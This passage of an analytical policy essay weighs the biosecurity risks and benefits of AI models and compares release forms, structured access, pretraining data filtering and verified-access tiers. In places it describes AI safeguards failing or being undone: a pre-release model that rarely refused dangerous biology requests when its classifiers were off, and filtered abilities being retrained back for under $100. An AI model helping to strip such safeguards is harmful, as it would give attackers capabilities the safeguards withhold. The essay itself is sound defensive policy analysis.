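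Manual skill may also be a weaker barrier than many people assume. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people use "tacit knowledge", meaning know-how that is hard to write down, to describe very different abilities. They estimate that someone can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, but that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group kept human cells alive and growing, but few people in either group completed the later tasks.

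Automation could lower the barrier further. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. The laboratory's builders still had to prepare the reagents and fix some equipment failures, and they did not measure how much the laboratory would help a novice.

### Anthropic's assessment of Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons. In August 2026 it made a stronger statement about Fable 5, writing that its assessments show the model "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor, meaning capabilities the actor could not find elsewhere. Anthropic had therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

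Anthropic is in a good position to know, because it can test the model without safeguards and see results that would be dangerous to publish. But it didn't say in the announcement who took part in the assessments, what they had to do or which other tools it used for comparison. An outsider can't tell whether "significant" means that a novice becomes somewhat more competent or that an expert saves a year. The company's interests don't show whether the claim is reliable either, because calling the model dangerous loses it customers in biology but also advertises how capable the model is.

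The statement is a good reason not to apply the 2025 trial results to Fable 5, but it does not give a value for *p*, which also depends on how many people want to carry out an attack, whether they would use the model, and whether they would complete all the other steps.

### Putting a number on the risk

Forecasters have tried to infer the risk of catastrophe from laboratory skill. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 "superforecasters" (people with a strong forecasting record), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They asked for the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

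After the forecasters learned the Active Site results, their median forecast fell to 0.2%. When the survey asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median was 0.7%, compared with 0.3% before. If AI caused all of that rise, it would add 0.4 percentage points, or 1 in 250 a year. That is above the break-even of 1 in 500 for an attack that kills 100,000 people, and far above 1 in 50,000.

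This estimate deserves little weight. The forecasts include laboratory accidents, the hypothetical trial result may never occur, and the added risk would come from all AI models together, so one company's restriction could remove only part of it. The forecasters also did badly on the question that had a known answer. They expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and the virologists' median was 40%, but the true figure was 5.2%.

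That record is a reason to be cautious about expert opinion in general. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that 70% of the more than 100 national security experts surveyed thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The survey shows that concern is widespread among people who follow the subject, but "meaningfully" could describe values of *p* above or below the break-even point. Reports of suspected misuse show that some people try, but they don't establish the probability of catastrophe either.

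### What scientists gain

The evidence on benefits is mostly about how scientists use AI. Issues in Science and Technology's *Charting a Course for AI in Science* cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools, up from 37% the year before. Only 27% thought they had adequate training, and only 22% of US researchers expected the tools to improve the quality of their work.

Time saved by AI helps patients only if it leads to a treatment or test that works. That may take a while, because someone still has to check the ideas AI produces. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats this checking as the new bottleneck in science.

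People sometimes misjudge how much AI helps them. During the Active Site trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped, while those with it became less convinced that it did.

Some results are closer to medicine. Anthropic had a research version of Claude design small proteins that attach to scorpion neurotoxins, work that might one day lead to an antivenom. Turner (2026), in *November 2026 links*, notes OpenAI's report that its GPT-6 models can design new proteins without specialised biology software. Neither advance in protein design is a measured improvement in anyone's health, and most candidate drugs fail before reaching the market.

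To estimate *B*, a provider would need to know how many more patients recover because researchers have the restricted capability. A survey about AI in general can't show this, since scientists may use AI mostly for writing, coding and reading papers, which a biology restriction wouldn't have to affect. But it would be wrong to set *B* to zero, because interviews for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) suggest that safeguards often restrict beneficial use.

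### Who has to prove what

Because so little is known about either side of the formula, a lot depends on who has to produce the evidence. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest essay from June 2026, an anonymous biologist argues that all technology is dual-use, so anyone who wants to restrict it must show that the balance of harm and benefit is unusually bad in this case. The biologist adds that companies generally build products to satisfy customers, and that few of those products have needed restrictions in advance. The biologist also accuses supporters of regulation of choosing examples that lasted, such as aircraft certification, and forgetting failures such as the old American controls on cryptography.

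The biologist also argues that progress in biology depends on slow experiments, which intelligence alone can't replace. On this view, capabilities are likely to grow gradually enough for governments to respond to real evidence when it appears.

This argument helps the biologist's side less than it seems to. If slow experiments hold back cures, a researcher loses less by waiting a few months for a better model, so *B* is smaller. Slow experiments would hold back attackers too, but attackers don't need to make a weapon safe or put it through a clinical trial. They could also copy a known pathogen instead of discovering a new one.

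The usual reply to the essay is that a catastrophe cannot be undone. A provider that restricts a hosted model too tightly can relax the restriction later, as Anthropic began to do with Fable 5 in August. If it loosens access and someone uses the model to start a pandemic, restricting it again won't reverse the deaths. METR similarly argues that releasing a model first and running a thorough trial afterwards is reasonable only if the developer can still tighten the safeguards (which rules out open weights) and the risk in the meantime is tolerable.

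Deaths from a delayed treatment are as irreversible as deaths from a catastrophe, so irreversibility alone can't decide whether to grant access. It matters more that waiting usually delays a benefit, while a catastrophe could kill millions of people before anyone could correct the policy.

Averaging over the provider's uncertainty also supports the reply. Suppose a provider thinks there is a 90% chance that opening its model would add no risk and a 10% chance that it would add a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. The average added risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, which is five times the break-even point in the original example. The provider should therefore restrict the model even though it believes the restriction is probably unnecessary. If it required proof of danger first, it would be ignoring the 10% chance of added risk.

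But someone has to justify the 10%, and the biologist has a point that anyone can assign a small probability to a terrible story. Advocates of open access could likewise claim a 1% chance that it would save a million lives a year. That would add 10,000 expected lives a year to the benefit and raise the break-even probability to roughly 1 in 4,500. The essay's insistence on "actual empirical data and careful study" is a fair response to both kinds of speculation.

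No experiment could settle whether the added probability is above or below 1 in 50,000 a year, so a workable rule would be to seek evidence from whoever can produce it. For Fable 5, that is mainly Anthropic. The biologist complains that outsiders can't inspect the company's biosecurity tests, and reports finding apparent errors in a biology test it did make available, including mouse data labelled as human. Anthropic can't publish everything, but it could show the tests to independent experts and say what results would lead it to lift the restriction. Those who want wider access could document the projects the restriction has stopped and explain why the fallback model wasn't good enough.

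According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and most of the cost of such a trial is fixed, so adding another model is straightforward. In the invented example, an unnecessary restriction leads to 100 additional deaths a year. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would be worth the money even if the better evidence only ended such a restriction a few months sooner.

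## Choosing a form of release

A provider that has weighed a capability's benefits against its risks has options between publishing it and keeping it secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks ways of releasing an AI system from fully closed to fully open. More open systems are easier for outsiders to study and audit, but their developers have less control over how people use them. The term "open" also covers several arrangements. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) notes that some developers publish a model's weights (its trained parameters) but withhold other components, such as the training data.

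### What the provider keeps and what users lose

| Form of release | What the provider can see | What it can change or withdraw | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | All use, because only its own staff have the model | Everything | The capability, though they may still get products made with it |
| Selected partners | The partners' use, if the provider hosts the model | Any partner's access | Everyone outside the group loses access |
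| Hosted access with conditions | Users' requests and the answers | The model, the rules and any account | Privacy, local use, and control over price and updates |
| Staged release | Use during the hosted stages | The timing and content of later stages | Time, while they wait for fuller access |
| Open weights with some data left out | Nothing once people run their own copies | Only future versions | Some ability in the area left out |
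| Full open release | Nothing once people run their own copies | Only future versions | Very little, apart from the cost of running the model |

Keeping a model in-house gives the strongest protection, provided nobody steals it. But only the developer's staff can study it, and Solaiman warns that the examples a company publishes may be cherry-picked. The public has to trust what the company says about how dangerous the model is and how well it works.

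Giving a few partners access brings some outside scrutiny at little extra risk. SecureBio, for example, had access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 26 October 2026, three weeks before the public release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused one set of dangerous biology requests when its separate classifiers were off. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of those requests. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in a backup layer, but OpenAI was able to fix it before the launch.

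Hosted access can serve millions of people, and the provider can correct mistakes at any time. It also has drawbacks for users. Privacy rules may forbid a hospital to send patient records to an outside company, and a field laboratory may have no reliable connection. Researchers also can't count on getting the same result twice. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports regular runs of the same biology prompts on models from ten developers. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. The change helped biologists, but a scientist who had tested the model in October could no longer have reproduced the results.

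Hosted models can also cost more, because any company can run an open-weight model and compete on price. In a small test described on bede.im, Opus 5's report cost $2.15, while an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a higher-rated one for $0.05.

A staged release becomes more open over time, so that the provider can study each stage before starting the next. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, while its staff and outside partners researched possible harms. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but Solaiman reports that the weights leaked after 12 days. A provider using staged release has to guard the model as carefully as if it never intended to publish it, and decide in advance what finding would stop the next stage.

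Anyone can build on an open-weight model without asking permission, which is a large part of the value of open weights to science. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, developers adapted 253 of the 1,196 biological AI models in its database from an existing model, most often from ESM-2, an open family of models trained on proteins. Full open release adds the training data and code, so others can look for errors in the data or train a modified version from scratch. A provider can try to restrict downloads to approved people, but Solaiman considers this unreliable because recipients can pass the files on.

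### Structured access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, makes the general case for letting people use a capability under conditions on who they are and what they do with it. A developer that publishes a model file loses control over how the model is used. Under structured access, the developer keeps the file and lets people use the model for some purposes but not others.

Restricting dangerous capabilities while sharing beneficial ones takes two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. A developer can build them into the model or into the procedure for getting access. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or vet customers and turn away anyone who wants diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing those rules by retraining the model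 or building a copy. They include limits on the number of requests, because someone who collects enough answers can train another model to imitate the original.

Shevlane prefers this to partial publication mainly because "how to" information can't be divided neatly into safe and dangerous parts. Anyone who knows enough to use the technology at all can use it for anything. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often gave offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with it unless they found substitute code online, and then they had the whole chatbot. The WHO group that considered redacting the H5N1 papers had much the same problem. A developer also can't take back published information if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

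Developers can put some controls on software that runs on users' own machines. For example, they can encrypt a model's weights so that the model works properly only with a secret key. Shevlane calls this approach "an uphill struggle" because developers have less control over how people use software on their own computers. It may still be necessary for products like self-driving cars, which can't depend on a constant internet connection.

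One objection to structured access is that it gives a lot of power to AI companies, which have a commercial interest in decisions about access. Solaiman adds that the large companies are mostly in Western countries, although people use their systems everywhere. Shevlane argues that governments can regulate access decisions, just as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. Shevlane also doubts that publishing a model spreads power as widely as people assume. Users can do what they like with a published model, but they have no say over what anyone else does with it. The people who benefit most may also already be powerful. For example, anyone can buy handcuffs, but they mainly help the police, who have the legal authority to use them.

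The point about freedom is correct, but it doesn't make a company's decisions more accountable. Regulation would do that, but in the United States companies still make most of these decisions themselves. The handcuffs comparison fits some capabilities better than others. Workplace surveillance software is useful mainly to employers, whereas an independent researcher without any authority can use an open model to find a security flaw.

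A separate objection is that restricting access hinders open science, because researchers often need to inspect or modify a model. Shevlane suggests that researchers could send an analysis program to the developer, which would run it on the model and return the results. Developers could also let users retrain a hosted model within limits, and a shared hosting centre could serve university laboratories that can't afford their own systems. These arrangements would restore some of the access researchers lose. Letting researchers repeat earlier experiments is harder, because the provider would have to keep old versions running with their old safeguards, including any weaknesses it has since found. It could perhaps do that for a small number of vetted researchers.

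### Influencing which technology comes first

Controls on access apply to capabilities that already exist. Funders and governments can sometimes also influence the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that they should consider how fast technologies develop relative to one another, as well as whether they are developed at all. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a principle for managing risk, which recommends bringing forward technologies that reduce the risks from others and sometimes delaying the risky ones. Its best-known example is low-emission energy, which can replace fossil fuels. In biology, a funder following the principle might fund better outbreak detection before tools that design viruses.

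To apply the principle, people have to predict what a technology will do and be able to change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. Changing the timing may be especially difficult for a single company, since a competitor can release the technology it has delayed.

Differential technology development changes which technologies exist at a given time, while differential access changes who can use a technology that already exists. The distinction matters for AI because the same model may be both the protection and the threat. A government can subsidise wind turbines without subsidising coal plants, but a developer can't speed up only the defensive uses of a model that finds software flaws, because attackers and defenders both want it to find those flaws. The developer can let defenders use the model first, so that patches reach users before attacks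 begin.

### Giving defenders an advantage

A 2025 framework for AI developers describes three approaches to differential access in computer security: Promote Access, Manage Access and Deny by Default. The choice depends on the model's abilities, the defenders who might use it, and the developer's goals. The framework grades a model's hacking skills from 0 (none) to 6 (those of a well-resourced state). A model's overall grade is its highest in any area. The criteria for defenders are how securely they could use the model and how much other people depend on them.

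Promote Access suits modest capabilities and those that open models already match. The developer makes the capability widely available and helps defenders adopt it. An energy company may have few AI specialists, so an account with an AI provider won't improve its security much. The framework suggests giving the firms that build its security products early access, financial support, and realistic systems on which to test those products.

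Manage Access is for medium-risk capabilities and some higher-risk ones. The developer gives vetted defenders more access than everyone else, usually through tiers. This lets more people benefit than a near-total ban would, but it is slower and more complicated to run, and smaller organisations may struggle to qualify.

Deny by Default is for extreme cases, such as a system that would give a criminal gang the hacking abilities of a state. Even then, the framework recommends finding a way for a few defenders to benefit. Otherwise, defenders may be unprepared when an attacker steals the model or builds something similar.

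One of its examples is a testing service. A company or government keeps the model to itself and uses it to imitate an attack by a hostile state on, say, a power network. It then tells the network's operator which weaknesses to fix. The operator gets better security without having the model. But the operator has to let the tester into sensitive systems, and may worry that a tester from an intelligence agency will exploit the flaws it finds. The service could also be too expensive for the organisations that need it most.

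The framework uses a model's abilities as a stand-in for its risk because real-world danger is so hard to estimate. This is a reasonable starting point, although abilities alone don't determine marginal risk. The approach is also harder to apply to biology. A software company can sometimes send out a patch within weeks, but a vaccine needs trials and manufacturing, so vaccine developers would need access much further ahead of a general release to provide the same protection.

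### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer that publishes weights can't rely on refusals or classifiers, because users can remove them. It can instead filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* gives the example of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants.

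*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this method by AISI and its collaborators. They trained versions of ESM-2 from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using either a full set of proteins or the same set without certain viral proteins. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. The researchers then tested how well each model could fill in hidden parts of a protein, predict the effects of mutations, and predict which distant parts of a protein touch each other.

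Filtering made the models worse with viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins largely unchanged. On mutations, the researchers measured how closely a model's ranking agreed with laboratory results, where 1 means perfect agreement. These are the improvements from the smallest model to the largest:

| Proteins tested | Gain without filtering | Gain with all viral proteins removed |
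|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | about 0.23 | about 0.23 |

The filtered models therefore got only about a third of the improvement on viruses. But most of the lost performance was on retroviruses (the family that includes HIV), which the unfiltered models had handled best. ESM-2 is fairly weak on viruses in general, which limits how much ability a filter can remove.

The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins, which restored almost all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this cost less than $80 in computing time. AISI's summary of the study, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), calls filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable". The $80 doesn't include the work of finding suitable data, although most of that data is public. The study also covers only one type of model,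 and it measures ability with viral proteins rather than ability to cause harm.

Earlier results for language models seemed more encouraging. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that filtering was much harder to undo than other safeguards for open weights. Casper said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after attempts to train it further. Restoring the lost performance took up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text). But Maiwald and colleagues calculate that this much training would cost less than $100 if a suitable dataset were available.

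Filtering is therefore a weak reason to publish a model that would be too dangerous unfiltered. Filtering may still be worth doing if the main worry is people who lack the skill to retrain a model, and it hinders legitimate users little, since a vaccine laboratory can restore what it needs as easily as an attacker can. GovAI expects filtering to slow or deter attackers, but not to block them. It also notes that general AI models can now help people remove these safeguards, so a lack of skill is less of an obstacle.

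Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them. Controlling data looks promising for protein models, because the ones they tested needed examples from a viral family to do well on that family. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports, however, that models trained on genomes in some cases quickly regained excluded knowledge by generalising between closely related species. Controls on data may therefore have to cover whole groups of viruses to work.

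The Chinese company Moonshot filtered the training data of a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched as a hosted service in October 2026 before publishing the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the filtered model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on the unfiltered data.

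Whether that was a responsible release depends on which model it is compared with. Moonshot's previous open model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3%, so the filtered model was still a huge advance. But DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so attackers could already get similar help elsewhere. The reduction was modest, probably because hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Moonshot's test also didn't measure how easily someone could train the missing ability back in. The protein study can't settle that either, since Kimi has nearly 3 trillion parameters, about a thousand times as many as the largest ESM-2 version, and recovery took more resources in larger models.

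A newer method might let a developer keep the dangerous ability for vetted users and publish a model without it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with separate modules for areas such as virology and cybersecurity. Removing a module removes most of what the model learned about that area. Training one modular model to provide five combinations of abilities cost a fifth as much as training five models on filtered data. Developers who release open weights would still have to find out how cheaply people could restore the removed abilities.

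### Matching the form to the capability

The form of release should depend mainly on whether anyone could reverse the harm from a capability's misuse, how much the capability would help defenders, and whether legitimate users need to run it on their own machines.

| Features of the capability | Suitable form | Signs of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible mass harm is plausible, and few defenders need direct use | No release, with products shared instead | Products arrive too late, or people with urgent needs have no substitute |
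| Severe harm is plausible, but some defenders can use the capability to protect many people | Selected partners | Attackers exploit weaknesses in organisations outside the group, or a partner leaks access |
| Many people have a legitimate use, and cutting off an account would limit the harm | Hosted access with conditions | Researchers leave for open models, or approved accounts keep turning up in attacks |
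| The risk is uncertain, but early use would reveal it, and defenders need time to prepare | Staged release | The weights leak, or bad findings at one stage don't delay the next |
| Users need local copies, and the harm would be tolerable even if some people restored the missing ability | Open weights with some data left out | Altered copies cause serious harm, or the filter spoils unrelated work |
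| Misuse would do little harm, or would add little to what people can already do | Full open release | Attackers achieve things with the model that they couldn't do before |

These features can favour different forms of release. A hospital may need to keep patient records on its own computers while using a capability that could help someone start a pandemic. The danger of irreversible harm should usually count for more here, because the provider can still publish the weights later. Meanwhile, the provider could give the hospital a narrower tool to run locally, such as one that analyses test results but can't design viruses.

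A provider will also find some mistakes much sooner than others. If hosted access is too loose, the provider may notice suspicious requests and close the accounts. If access is too strict, it may see only a refused application or an abandoned account, so it has to ask people what they were trying to do. After an open release, it can't see how people use the model and will probably learn of misuse from victims, the police or outside researchers. AISI warns of a similar problem for biological tools whose developers publish only some of the details. If coding agents can rebuild such a tool from its paper, people may be using copies that its developer doesn't know about.

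## Setting tiers of access

A provider that keeps a model on its own computers can set up access tiers, which are levels of permission that each have their own eligible users, allowed tasks and safeguards. For example, the public might get help with textbook biology, registered laboratories could also analyse viral sequences, and a few vaccine groups could ask how a virus is likely to evolve.

A provider designing a tier has to rate how dangerous the capability is, choose which tasks to allow, say who can apply, decide which safeguards to relax, and set how long approval lasts. Each choice limits the others. Riskier tasks call for stricter checks, which take longer and shut out people who can't produce the paperwork. A provider that can monitor how people use the model can check applicants less strictly, because it has another chance to catch a mistaken approval.

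### Rating the tool

Biological AI tools are specialised models trained mainly on biological data. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts them into four risk levels and matches each level to a group of users. Carter and Butchello wrote the framework for NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, after interviewing developers, funders and biosecurity experts.

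| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | General model of protein or genome sequences that nobody has validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Redesigns one gene-therapy virus to avoid patients' existing immunity, and is unlikely to work on other viruses | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
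| 4 (high) | Trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

Hosting a tool lowers the entry requirement by one level, because the host can monitor use and keep the safeguards in place. Carter and Butchello also consider hosting fairer, since many people who are free to download a model don't have the computers or expertise to run it.

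To rate a tool, a developer starts from a list of ways tools of its type could help someone cause harm. The rating goes up if the developer used new experimental data, if the tool can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms. New data matters because these tools are limited mainly by the data available, so a model trained on unpublished measurements may do things no other model can.

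This method rates what a tool can do, which is only part of the risk. Carter and Butchello point out that a proper assessment would also cover how likely an attacker is to succeed with the tool, and that many developers have no access to people who could judge that. Developers also have a motive to rate their own tools low, since an open tool attracts more users and citations.

A rating can also become outdated when another laboratory publishes new results. If one showed that a level 2 model's designs worked as predicted, the model would arguably belong at a higher level, but hundreds of people might already have copies. The framework relies on licences to limit this spread. At level 2, the licence should let users share the model only with other legitimate users, and at levels 3 and 4 it should forbid sharing altogether. If a model leaks anyway, the developer can complain that the licence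 was broken but can't reverse the leak. For the riskier tools, Carter and Butchello suggest a protected computing environment where approved users can work with the weights but can't take them away.

Current practice is much less restrictive than this. ESM-2, the open protein model that many other biological models build on, looks like a level 2 tool, yet anyone can download it. Under the framework, its developers would have asked each user for an email address and an affiliation. Many of the experts interviewed thought registration like this would reduce risk without much trouble for users. It is too late to restrict ESM-2 this way, but its successors could require registration.

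The framework's other main principle is fair access. The usual signs of legitimacy, such as an email address at a known institution, favour rich and established organisations over new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. Carter and Butchello therefore let applicants who lack the standard credentials offer a reasonable explanation. One interviewee wanted a person rather than an automated check to weigh these explanations, and another participant wanted free or cheap access for every legitimate user.

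University laboratories that give their tools away will struggle to control access to them. A human reviewer costs money, and a free tool brings in no income to pay one. Even a simple registration system can lapse when the student who runs it graduates. The framework proposes that funders pay for shared hosting platforms, which is sensible because laboratories could then share a vetting office instead of each running their own.

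### Rating the data

A proposal published in *Science* in February 2026 would put the controls on data, using five Biosecurity Data Levels that range from level 0 (no controls) to level 4 (the strictest).

Developers can make a model harder to copy by restricting access to its training data. As Carter and Butchello explain, anyone with a model's code, its training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent, so guarding the weights achieves little when the code and data are public. If the data is private, the developer can publish the code for other scientists to examine and still control who has a working model. Data controls could also make filtering harder to undo, because anyone retraining a filtered model would need the data that was filtered out.

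Data levels can do little about sequences already in public databases. They would matter most for new measurements, such as large experiments on how mutations change what a virus does. Rating these in advance is difficult because a future model may learn more from the same dataset than today's models can. Controls could also slow down work unrelated to AI, such as when a public-health laboratory compares samples during an outbreak. But light controls needn't cause delays. GISAID, a major database of flu genomes, already requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms.

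CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, also plans to have tiers in its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, an AI platform for vaccine development. Screening requests is simpler for a platform with one purpose than for a general AI company. CEPI can check whether a request relates to making vaccines, while a company like OpenAI has to separate vaccine work from everything else people do with biology.

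### Tiers in the running programmes

Giving a whole model one rating doesn't work well when the model has a very wide range of abilities. Anthropic's two most capable models of November 2026, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share the same underlying model, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is for general use and has safeguards that limit it in risky areas, while Mythos is for vetted users. In programmes like this, tiers differ mainly in which safeguards the company relaxes.

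OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access to a family of models OpenAI built for biologists. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program has separate provisions for standard and high-risk use. Anthropic also has a programme for computer security, with terms set out in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Programme and tier | Tasks it opens | Who can apply | Cap on users |
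|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Reviewing literature, analysing data, interpreting protocols, planning experiments | Organisations with a business agreement; laboratories at US universities | None given |
| GPT-Rosalind Research | "Frontier biological work", including with the newer GPT-6 model | Organisations that pass a further review | No number, but only a "limited set" of organisations has the GPT-6 model |
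| Life Sciences Verification Program | Advanced biology with Mythos 5.2 | Life scientists, subject to vetting | None given |
| Cyber: Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a suspected flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Cyber: Red Team | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Organisations whose testers do this as their core work | 75 |
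| Cyber: Specialized | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and aircraft controls | Organisations, after a review involving the US government | 25 |

The pages describing these programmes don't set a renewal date for any of the tiers.

Discovery users get an older model than GPT-6 and stricter monitoring than Research users, although their work is safer. The reason is that Research applicants go through an additional review, so OpenAI knows more about them before they start. OpenAI makes up for the lighter review of Discovery applicants by monitoring them more closely once they have access.

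Biology programmes could copy the way Anthropic limits its top security tier, Specialized Access. Applicants must list the activities they can't carry out with Red Team Access. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, because most people who protect a grid do ordinary defensive work, and Anthropic directs them to Defense Access. This keeps the top tier small without denying most applicants anything they need.

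Some limits apply even at the top tier. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data at every tier, and approval for security work does not relax its biology safeguards. A company that relaxed all its safeguards for a trusted customer would take on risks unrelated to that customer's reason for applying.

### Three applicants

Suppose three applicants want help with the same dangerous respiratory virus. A university vaccine group wants to predict which mutations would let the virus escape the antibodies its vaccine produces. A diagnostics start-up wants to know which parts of the virus are changing, so that its test keeps working. A student is writing a dissertation on how AI models make such predictions. All three need to understand how mutations affect a protein on the virus's surface, but the vaccine group's question would most interest an attacker.

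Under the NTI framework, a tool that answered the vaccine group's question well would probably be at level 4, since its developer would have trained it on data about a dangerous virus and validated it with new experiments. The vaccine group has a grant and a specific project, so it could have the full model. The start-up has a good reason to use the tool but may not need its own copy, so it should use the hosted version. Access for a new company with no publications would depend on the reviewer accepting its explanation of its work.

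The student needs only a university email address to use a hosted level 3 tool, but level 4 also requires a reason for access and some link to the scientific community. Carter and Butchello want developers to accept checking and reproducing other people's work as a reason whenever possible, so a dissertation that tested the tool's published results might qualify, especially with a supervisor's support. If the student only wants to learn how such models work, they could learn much the same thing from a general protein model at level 2.

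Biosecurity Data Levels would classify the files the applicants ask for. The student needs no permission to work with level 0 data. The start-up may need only ordinary sequences, which show where the virus has changed but not what the changes do. The vaccine group would probably face the most controls. It wants measurements of how mutations alter the virus's behaviour. It may also produce more of these measurements, and would then have to control who sees its results.

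At OpenAI, the vaccine group would need the Research tier if the Discovery tier's safeguards blocked its predictions. The start-up could qualify for Discovery, which covers data analysis and experiment planning, if it has a business agreement with OpenAI. It couldn't build GPT-Rosalind into a product for hospitals, because OpenAI approves the model only for internal work. The student can't apply alone, but at a US university, the head of the student's laboratory could apply and add the student as a user. Otherwise, the student has access to the same models as the public.

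Anthropic's life sciences programme would presumably treat the vaccine group's request as high-risk use and the start-up's as standard use, and leave the student on the public model unless a laboratory took responsibility for the work. The Cyber Verification Program wouldn't help any of them with the virus. But if the student also looked for security flaws in open-source software, Anthropic would accept an individual application for Defense Access and aim to decide it in two days. An individual can therefore get more access for security work than through OpenAI's biology programme. The difference is defensible because an epidemic can't be fixed with a patch, as a software flaw can.

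The vaccine group gets the fullest access in every biology scheme, even though its question is the most dangerous of the three. Its need is greater, and a provider can check its claims through its grant, biosafety office and colleagues. The start-up's access is less secure, and commercial rules sometimes restrict it more than its risk would justify. Google DeepMind, for example, lets academic and other noncommercial users download the weights of AlphaFold 3, but a company can use only the hosted version.

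### Too few tiers

If a scheme has only a public tier and one very exclusive tier, most researchers get the same access as the public. This was roughly the position of biologists using Anthropic's models in August 2026. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* described a plan for the heads of academic and nonprofit laboratories, who could add their researchers once the company had verified them. But those working in biology and chemistry were still limited to Opus-class models. Anthropic could offer these verified researchers more usage, but it had no tier that gave them more capable models because they were verified. It was only starting to enrol people in a programme that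 would give life scientists Mythos-class models.

The break-even calculation can show how much benefit is lost without a middle tier. In the earlier invented example, open access would save 1,000 lives a year and an attack would kill 10 million people. If the benefit comes equally from 10,000 researchers and the provider admits only 200 of them, restricted access keeps 2% of the benefit, or 20 lives a year, ignoring any help from the fallback model.

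Now suppose the provider adds a middle tier for 5,000 more researchers. It opens the safer tasks, which account for 80% of what full access is worth to them. That saves another 400 lives a year (half of 1,000, times 0.8). Some attackers will get into the new tier, so suppose the share of added misuse that the restriction prevents falls from 50% to 45%. The extra expected deaths are then 5% of 10 million, or 500,000, multiplied by *p*, the yearly chance that open access would add an attack. The middle tier is worth having if

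500,000 × *p* < 400

which means that *p* must be below 1 in 1,250. The restriction also has to do better than open access. With both tiers it keeps 420 of the 1,000 lives, so it costs 580 a year, and it prevents 45% of the added misuse. It therefore beats open access if *p* is above 580 divided by 4.5 million, or about 1 in 7,800. Between those two values, the provider should restrict the capability and also have a middle tier.

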